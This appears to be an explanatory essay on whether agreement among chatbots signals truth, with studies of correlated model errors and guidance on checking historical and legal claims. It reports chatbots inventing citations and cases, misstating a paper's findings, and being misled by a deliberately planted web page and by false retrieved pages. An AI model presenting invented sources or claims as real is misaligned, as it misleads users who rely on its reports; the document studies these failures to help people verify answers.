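Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones. The majority was right on about 91% of the pairs when all nine models agreed, but on only 63% when at least one disagreed. Unanimity was therefore a reason for more confidence but not proof, since unanimous answers were wrong about one time in eleven.

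Kohli's results also count against relying on different brands. The most correlated pair was Claude with Gemini, at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o with Claude, at 0.59. The two OpenAI models were less correlated, at 0.44. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel's value to 1.93 votes. When Kohli told all nine models to reason step by step, their errors became more alike.

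Judging sentence pairs is very different from historical or legal research, and many of the pairs were ambiguous enough to divide people too. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, though, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth about twice as many votes as the models. That comparison may overstate the value of human panels, because it draws human answers at random from a pool and so can't detect annotators who regularly make the same mistakes.

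Averages over pairs of models can also hide how often every model is wrong at once. In a made-up example, every model gets the same 3% of questions wrong, and each model errs independently on 10% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 12.7% of questions. Two models are both wrong on about 4%, and ten are all wrong on about 3%. If the errors were completely independent, ten models with a 12.7% error rate would all be wrong about once in a billion questions. Adding models quickly reduces the chance that all of them are wrong on the other 97% of questions, but they will still all be wrong on the 3%.

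Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all wrong on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Someone who asked just three of the models would have received three wrong answers on at least those 17 problems.

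Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to the models with and without multiple-choice options. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model got the same ten wrong (12.7%). Even a weak model can guess the right answer from a list of options, and one lucky guess is enough to prevent a unanimous failure. People rarely give a chatbot four options, so the higher figure is closer to ordinary use.

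However, a user would not necessarily have seen the models agree on all ten questions, because Chen counts models as failing together even if their wrong answers differ. A user who saw two different answers to an open question would have had some warning. A panel of five language models also marked the open answers, and those models may have shared some errors too.

Taking a majority vote among chatbots can be less accurate than relying on the best one. Chen tried every combination of three from a group of 15 models. On the harder of two tests, the majority was on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On the easier test, the difference was about 2 points. A user who trusts two free chatbots over one better one may be making this mistake, although it is hard to know which chatbot is best on a particular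 subject.

When models are about equally accurate, asking different ones works better than asking one repeatedly. In Chen's comparison, votes among three different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average than votes among three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. If we use these correlations in the first worked example, a claim that is false 10% of the time after one answer would be false roughly 8.5% of the time if the same chatbot repeated it, and roughly 5.3% of the time if a different one agreed.

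### Why different models make the same mistake

Comparing chatbots is especially likely to miss popular misconceptions, such as the belief that executioners wore masks, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as misconceptions and misleadingly worded statements, and that this may be why changing the model family helps so little. They didn't test this explanation directly.

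*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) gives some support for the idea that certain questions are hard for all models. The researchers put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and checked the answers by hand. Many models failed on the same questions, though GPT-5 did so less often than the others. Hallucinations were more common on questions about history. But the researchers had kept many of the questions because models got them wrong in earlier trials, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on the same questions in ordinary use.

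Chatbots can also agree about things nobody has ever written about, which shared misconceptions can't explain. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) told models to write multiple-choice questions about concepts the models invented, in 17 subjects including history and law, and to mark one option as correct. Other models then answered the questions without seeing which option was marked. Because the concepts were invented, the expected score was 25%, but the 13 models, from four families, chose the marked option 54% of the time.

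In a second version, the model wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept, then a question based on that paragraph. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet they chose the marked option 86% of the time. The marked option was often the longest, which explains part of the result, but always choosing the longest would have scored much lower. The researchers also tried to guess the answers and did much worse than the models.

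Zhou and colleagues note that the models had similar designs, training text and training methods. Models from before ChatGPT could not match one another in this way, while some recent models could do so after pretraining, before any training as assistants. This suggests that pretraining is at least part of the cause. Two models can therefore agree on the same invented claim for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

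The models in that study are old, and it is easier for two chatbots to pick the same one of four options than to invent the same thing. Two chatbots that both prefer one description of a fictional treaty would not necessarily both invent that treaty. The risk of false agreement is greater when a user supplies the invention, for example by asking Gemini about a treaty that ChatGPT made up.

Some models in the study declined to answer, but mostly in the first version. They almost never did so after a paragraph had shaped the question. The models were better at spotting an invented concept when asked directly whether the paragraph described a real one than when the question assumed the concept was real and offered "this concept does not exist" as a fifth option. Asking whether something exists is therefore probably safer than asking for details about it, though the chatbot's answer may still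 be wrong.

Web search can give two chatbots the same bad source, so their agreement may reflect only that source. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), models from three companies received the same false pages and reached an agreement score of 0.96 while being wrong 99% of the time.

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that within 24 hours both ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. A user who compared their answers would have found that they agreed, although both came from the same joke article.

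In this case a third chatbot would have helped. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini also repeated the article's false claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. A Business Insider journalist then tried to displace Germain as champion with an article about a rival contest, but failed. Germain thinks his claim persisted mainly because other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining the trick.

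But chatbots that search the web don't usually cite the same pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that four AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, cited for identical questions on one day in June. In 85% of 73 pairwise comparisons, the two tools cited none of the same pages, and in 60% they cited none of the same websites. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single planted page causes shared errors less often than Germain's experiment might imply.

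The overlap may be greater on obscure subjects, where there are fewer pages to find. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI search tools to choose between two brands, some world-famous and some known mainly to enthusiasts. The AI tools' sources overlapped with each other by about one percentage point more for the lesser-known brands. The effect is small, and findings about products such as coffee makers may not apply to questions about pardons. Different pages can also repeat the same original mistake, as circular sourcing shows, so a user can't assume that two different sets of links are independent sources.

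Users often paste the same question into each chatbot, so a false assumption or missing detail in it can cause the same error in every answer. For example, if a tenant in Leeds doesn't name a country, three chatbots could all answer with American rules.

This is the one cause that users can easily remove. They can word the question differently for each chatbot, leave out the answer they expect and add the facts that the answer depends on, such as the place and date. A neutral question stops the user from introducing a new shared mistake, but it won't correct a myth that all the models have learned.

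### When agreement is better evidence

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, they are sometimes right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance. On one question, all 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong, and on six others 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

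A near-unanimous answer that conflicts with a reference is therefore a good reason to recheck the reference, but not to trust every answer that several chatbots share. Bradley calls these cases exceptional and says that the answer key was right for most questions. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from roughly chance level to complete agreement.

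Faulty answer keys must also account for some of the shared errors in other studies, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. These studies include Kim and colleagues' and Ding's, both of which used multiple-choice questions. Ding found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared wrong answers more often than chance would produce. Faulty keys are unlikely to account for most of the shared errors, however, because Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between text outputs on simple, carefully checked statements, where hardly any answers were marked incorrectly.

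Agreement between chatbots is most useful for catching invented citations. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references in four scientific and technical fields and looked them up in three scholarly databases. Of the titles named by only one model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more.

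An author, title and year can combine in so many ways that two models inventing references separately will rarely invent the same one, so their errors are close to independent. But both models can repeat a real article that is cited often. Repetition by a single model helped identify real references for the same reason. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

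The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because Naser counted references as invented if they didn't match a database record closely enough, and more than half of these were probably real works with garbled details. The filter also discards real references that only one model gives, and an obscure local history is more likely to be lost this way than a famous article. Naser didn't test court cases or history books. Each model also answered without access to the others' references, so the figures don't apply to a user who shows Gemini a title from ChatGPT and asks whether it is real.

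Even when five chatbots name the same reference, they may misdescribe what it says. Naser checked whether each work existed, not whether it supported what a model might cite it for. For example, several models could correctly name Federalist No. 74 but all misreport what Hamilton argued in it.

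## Checking a claim against its source

In *Berthold and Emanuel Lasker* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about two chess-playing brothers, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that in the 1880s Berthold, the elder, "developed" what later became Fischer Random chess. In this variant, chance decides the order of the pieces on the back row, so players can't rely on memorised openings. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, introduced it in 1996. Cowen linked to an answer from o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

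David Barry, who blogs as pappubahry, tried to trace the claim and found that o3 had either named no source or cited works that didn't exist. He published a post calling the claim a hallucination and Cowen gullible. He also asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Mann, 2025) quotes its reply, which traced the claim to Cowen's own post and included the advice "Treat that as a rumor."

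Cowen answered that the third volume of a Lasker biography confirmed it all, and that he had a copy at home. Barry got hold of the book, Forster, Negele and Tischbierek's *Emanuel Lasker Volume III* (2022). According to page 13, a random setup of the pieces was popular at Berlin's Café Royal in the 1880s, "championed by Lasker's brother Berthold". Barry quoted the passage in *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*, called it close enough to what Cowen wrote, and withdrew the words "misinformation", "hallucinated" and "gullibility".

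Barry withdrew only part of his criticism. The biography describes the idea as more than two hundred years old, so Berthold, born in 1860, can't have been the first to think of it, and "developed" is too strong. Berthold may have thought of it independently or heard it from someone else. Barry also stands by his criticism of o3's answer, which was full of errors and invented references. He objects that Cowen linked only to that answer even though he owned the book, which sent readers to a bad source and gave no credit to the historians who had found the story.

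### What Barry's search had shown

Barry's search showed that o3's references were worthless, but the claim could still be true, because a model can state something true and then invent a reference for it. Hancock's court declaration, for example, cited two invented articles for claims that real articles supported.

An invented reference is some evidence against the claim it was cited for. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot invents references for 30% of its true claims about an obscure subject and 60% of its false ones. Finding an invented reference then doubles the odds that the claim is false, so a claim that had an even chance of being true now has a one in three chance. That is a good reason not to publish the claim, though not enough to announce that it is false.

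GPT-5's advice was sensible if "rumor" meant an unconfirmed claim. But GPT-5 had only failed to find a source, and the passage was in a printed book, so neither its doubt nor its agreement could settle whether o3's claim was true. Barry learned more by reading one page of the biography than by asking both models.

Barry had missed some clues. Cowen's post dated the idea to the 1880s and o3's answer to about 1890–1892, so Cowen probably had another source. The summary of o3's working text also mentioned the biography, under the wrong title. Barry found an extract from one of the first two volumes, which didn't support the claim, and looked no further. The publisher's free extract from the third volume includes the index, where Forster and colleagues list Berthold as an advocate of "random piece setup" on page 13. Barry most regrets cutting a sentence from his first draft, to make the post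 punchier, that acknowledged the claim might be true anyway.

Some pages also still repeat his original verdict despite the retraction. Mann, who was warning against false beliefs, wrote in September 2025 that Barry "mostly debunks" the claim, and had added no correction by mid-2026. A reader who finds only that page will come away with a false belief about a chess player.

### Checking a historical claim

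Anyone checking a historical claim needs to know whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim as worded, and what sources it relies on.

A library catalogue or a publisher's website will usually show whether a book exists. For articles, Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, passes on a tip from medical librarians to search for the exact title in Google Scholar, but warns that invented citations appear there too. A search result may mean only that somebody else cited the same non-existent article, so the checker should look for the article itself, or at least for the journal issue that should contain it.

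The next step is to read the passage and compare it with the claim, word by word if necessary. In the Lasker case, the difference between "championed" and "developed" decides whether Berthold promoted an old idea or created a new one. Quotations need the same care. Ojala points out that the famous line from the film *Apollo 13*, "Houston, we have a problem", is a shortened version of what the astronauts said, which was "Houston, we've had a problem here." (Her column attributes the words to Jim Swigert. His name was Jack.)

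A real source can also have nothing to do with the claim. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), a researcher describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It did not test memory or contain that figure.

The third step is the easiest to skip. The Lasker biography cites page 289 of the October 1936 issue of *Deutsche Schachzeitung*, a German chess magazine. Barry couldn't find that year's issues online, so he didn't read the cited page. The issue appeared about fifty years after the events at the Café Royal and eight years after Berthold's death, so its account may be somebody's recollection. A blogger can reasonably rely on a careful biography and name it, but a historian writing about the variant's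 origins would want to see the magazine, and preferably something written in the 1880s.

Researchers made mistakes by skipping this step long before chatbots existed. Ojala recalls that scientists cited "O. Uplavici" as the author of an 1887 paper on dysentery. The author was Jaroslav Hlava, and the supposed name was the paper's Czech title, which means "On Dysentery". Nobody corrected the error until 1938. Anyone who could read Czech would have noticed it on opening the paper, so many of those who cited Uplavici had presumably copied the reference from one another.

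### Checking a legal claim

Checking a legal claim starts with the official text. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment about lawyers who filed false material, gives a simple example. A barrister had written that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house a homeless person who has asked for a review of its decision. Under the act, the council "may" do so. Whether or not a chatbot contributed to the mistake, anyone could have found it by reading one sentence of the statute.

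The court lists the places where lawyers in England and Wales should check their research: the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The first two are free. Queensland Courts' *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for people without a lawyer, recommends similar free databases for Australia. It also warns that chatbots may give outdated law or the law of another country.

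An official website can still mislead someone who doesn't check the date. British Columbia's site has the text of its *Condominium Act* (1996), with a note at the top that the province repealed it on 1 July 2000. The text is genuine, but an owner who copied a section into a letter today would be relying on a repealed law. The version that applies is usually the one in force when the events took place.

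If the answer cites a case, the checker must also find out whether the case exists, what the court decided, and whether the decision still stands. Party names alone may not identify the case, because the same parties may have been in court several times. Many countries give each judgment a neutral citation, which doesn't depend on any publisher. For example, 2017 BCCA 414 is judgment number 414 of British Columbia's Court of Appeal in 2017. The decision is usually near the end of the judgment, after both sides' arguments. To find out whether the decision still stands, the checker needs a database that lists later cases citing it, and must read any that might have changed the rule.

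### The Geismayrs' loft

Robert and Michelle Geismayr bought a home near a ski resort in British Columbia in October 2020. The previous owner had added a loft without permission, and the owners' association (called a strata corporation there) had refused to approve it afterwards. The Geismayrs read the minutes recording that refusal before completing the purchase. When the association refused again in 2023, they represented themselves at a tribunal that handles such disputes and argued that the association had treated them unfairly.

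The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970* (2025) reports that the couple cited ten cases in which they said courts had ruled that an association could not make owners remove alterations. They gave their source as a "Conversation with Copilot" (Microsoft's chatbot). The decision has enough detail to show the legal check step by step.

Under section 70(4) of the current statute, the Strata Property Act, an owner who wants to make a non-habitable part of a home habitable must get a unanimous vote of the owners and an amendment to an official schedule. A regulation makes an exception for additions of less than 10% of the habitable area and less than 20 square metres, but the owner still needs the association's written approval beforehand. The tribunal found that the loft was within these limits, so the previous owner should have asked for approval first. The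 association's bylaws did not require approval for a loft, so a person who checked only those would have got the wrong answer.

A layperson could have found part of this without reading the statute. The Government of British Columbia's *Unit entitlement* explains in fairly plain language how owners can change the habitable area of their homes. The British Columbia Law Institute's *BC Court of Appeal clarifies meaning of “habitable area”* covers a ruling on the same section. The court held that the schedule must change when the habitable area grows or shrinks, not whenever an owner improves it.

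The place and the date also need checking. "Strata" is also a common term in parts of Australia, so a search without "British Columbia" could return the wrong country's rules. The loft was in place by February 2019 and the disputed refusal came in 2023, so a checker would look for changes to the act between those dates.

The ten cases Copilot listed had party names and years but no citations, which should have been a warning. Nine did not exist. The tenth had the name of a real dispute, *The Owners, Strata Plan LMS 2768 v. Jordison*. The tribunal found three 2013 court decisions in that dispute, none of which concerned unauthorised alterations. A search for the name would have seemed to confirm Copilot's answer, so the Geismayrs would have had to read all three decisions to discover that it was wrong.

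The real cases were much less helpful to the Geismayrs. In *Kunzler*, from 2021, the Court of Appeal treated an owner's reasonable expectations as relevant to whether a decision was unfair, but not decisive. Three of the tribunal's own decisions from 2024 held that owners can't reasonably expect approval for work already done without it. Those decisions did not bind the tribunal, but it agreed with them and dismissed the claim. Some facts did support the Geismayrs, including an engineer's report that the loft was sound and three ski seasons of rentals after they had sealed it off. But the tribunal accepted that approving the loft could encourage other owners to build before seeking approval.

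The decision dates from February 2025, so anyone relying on it today would have to check that the legislature hasn't amended the act since and that no court has overruled the cases. It is still a far better starting point than Copilot's list, because a recent judgment on the same question cites the relevant sections and the leading cases and shows how someone with authority applied them to a set of facts. For people without legal training, finding one such judgment and following its references is probably easier than assembling the law from scratch.

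### Why absence is hard to prove

Court decisions are public and numbered, so the tribunal could say flatly that nine of the cases did not exist. Historical records are much less orderly, and a person who can't find a document may not know whether a chatbot invented it or an archivist filed it under another name.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives many historians use, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

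The Red Cross also explains in the notice that a failed search doesn't mean it is withholding information. The reference may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made it up. The Red Cross recommends its online catalogue and published scholarship that cites its archives, and it offers help from its archivists. However, it goes too far in claiming that chatbots always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. Some current models often decline to answer.

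Librarians face the same difficulty. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University says that she can't prove definitively that an article doesn't exist, but she can tell people where she would expect to find it if it were real, and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that any citation she received referred to a real source, even if it was hard to get.

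How much a failed search proves depends on how often the same search would find something real. Suppose half the doubtful references that reach a library are genuine, and a search finds 95% of genuine journal articles. If it finds nothing, the chance that the article exists is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

Now suppose the reference is to an unpublished letter. Archives often catalogue letters by the box, so a search might find only 40% of genuine ones. After a failed search, the chance that the letter exists is still (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), or about 38%. These figures are invented, but they explain why Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

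Her library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it now receives by email. Only some of these include invented citations, and the article doesn't explain how the staff recognise a question written by ChatGPT.

Invented titles can also reach libraries through people who never asked a chatbot. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelancer had made with AI and not checked. The list attributed fake titles to real authors. 404 Media's *Librarians are being asked to find AI hallucinated books* reports that Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, then received requests for those titles. Readers who had seen a title in the newspaper had some reason to think the library was at fault.

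It is much easier to show that something is missing from a complete list, such as the US Department of Justice's list of pardons, or from a single document. For example, a person can search the full text of a book for a quotation and, if nothing turns up, be fairly sure that it isn't there, allowing for scanning errors and different editions. A claim that names a page is therefore much easier to disprove than one that mentions "a letter in the archives".

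### What checking costs

Illingworth, an experienced academic, estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it takes perhaps ten. Both estimates assume that the source is real and online. Checking 40 claims in a video script would therefore take between 80 minutes and 6 hours 40 minutes, or less if several claims share a source. Hogne, who made the Black Death video, spends about eight hours on each video, so even the two-minute checks would add about a sixth to his working time.

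Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often it finds an error and how much harm the error would do. If 5% of claims are false and a two-minute check catches them all, the person checking spends 40 minutes for each error found. With a ten-minute check, that rises to 200 minutes. Either is a lot of time to spend catching a wrong detail in a private conversation, but little to spend preventing a missed court deadline or a false quotation in a printed book. It makes sense to start with the names, numbers, quotations and legal rules that other people will rely on.

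People who complain to Illingworth that checking cancels out the time the chatbot saved are sometimes right. A chatbot can save users time finding sources, but they still have to read them, as they would without a chatbot. Users keep that saving after the check if the references are real, but looking for invented references may take longer than searching the library catalogue would have.

Other people spend much of the time that checking takes. At the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, a psychologist asked a librarian for help with the references in a published paper, and the librarian couldn't find them. Retraction Watch's journalists then contacted the author repeatedly, according to *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026). She supplied a set of articles that mostly didn't match her reference list, then a new list of 25 sources, all apparently real. She said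 the paper's content and claims had not changed.

The claims may well be right, since an invented reference doesn't make a claim false. But a new list of references doesn't show that the new sources support the claims. To find out, someone would have to read all 25. At Illingworth's figure of ten minutes each, a reader would spend more than four hours on checks that the author could have done as she wrote.

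In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* (2026), Jinio and Lastimosa conclude that AI is shifting librarians' work towards slow verification and correction. Their evidence is 19 comments from Reddit threads they started, which probably attracted people with complaints. However, the accounts from Michigan and Virginia are similar. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification, so people who use chatbots will have to do more of the checking themselves.

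### Which checks help non-experts

Links are the most common aid. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, links alone made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. But the experiment doesn't show how well an untrained reader would handle a 40-page judgment or a link that doesn't support the sentence beside it.

Illingworth's prompt asks the chatbot to give the source's author, title and year for every factual statement, quote the exact sentence that supports it, and warn the reader if the source found only a correlation. The reader can then search the document for the quoted sentence in seconds. Illingworth acknowledges that the chatbot may invent the sentence, but this search makes an invented one easy to expose. He uses the prompt himself but hasn't tested it on other people.

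There is better evidence for the problem the prompt addresses. Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did. For 100 medical articles, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models were mostly worse, though Claude models stayed close to the texts. A 2026 study of six models found that extra instructions can make them less likely to present a correlation as a cause. Such instructions may improve a summary, but the user still needs to read the passage.

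The evidence on automated citation checkers is less direct. These checkers look up each reference in a database and flag those they can't match, which is quick and requires no knowledge of the subject. Naser's lookups worked similarly and probably rejected many real works cited with garbled details, so a beginner who deleted everything a checker flagged could lose good sources. A checker can also pass a bad reference, because some databases contain invented citations and because a real title may have nothing to do with the claim. *Jordison* would probably have passed a search by name. Software that also compares the claim with the text of the source could catch more, but if it relies on a language model, it may misread the source too.

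Another approach is to use the chatbot only to find sources and take every fact from the sources themselves. The University of Queensland's *Legal research using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives law students similar advice. They can use AI to identify key concepts, build search terms and do background research that leads them to statutes and cases. English judges have stricter guidance, which the High Court of Justice quotes in *Ayinde*. The guidance describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify independently, but possibly useful as a reminder of "material you would recognise as correct". Non-experts rarely recognise the right answer, so they benefit only if they can verify the answer they get.

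How well this works depends on whether the sources are real. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) discusses its author's paper, which found that models with web access still invented citations in economics. A critic objected that the paper had tested only GPT-4o, already a weak model by then. Illingworth reports a much better experience in late 2026, saying chatbots have "pretty much stopped" giving him invented references and sometimes show him useful work he had never read. But he is only one, experienced user, and the trial with law students is stronger evidence that access to sources helps.

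A chatbot can return five real articles that all support the user's first idea and leave out the one that refutes it, and reading the five carefully won't fix that. Asking for evidence on both sides, as Caulfield suggests, may bring up some of the missing sources. A librarian can also help, particularly when the user doesn't know which catalogue or archive should hold the record. WKAR reports that some people now come to Marcyk's library wanting help verifying an answer they already have in mind. They will get more from the visit if they also ask what else there is to read on the question.
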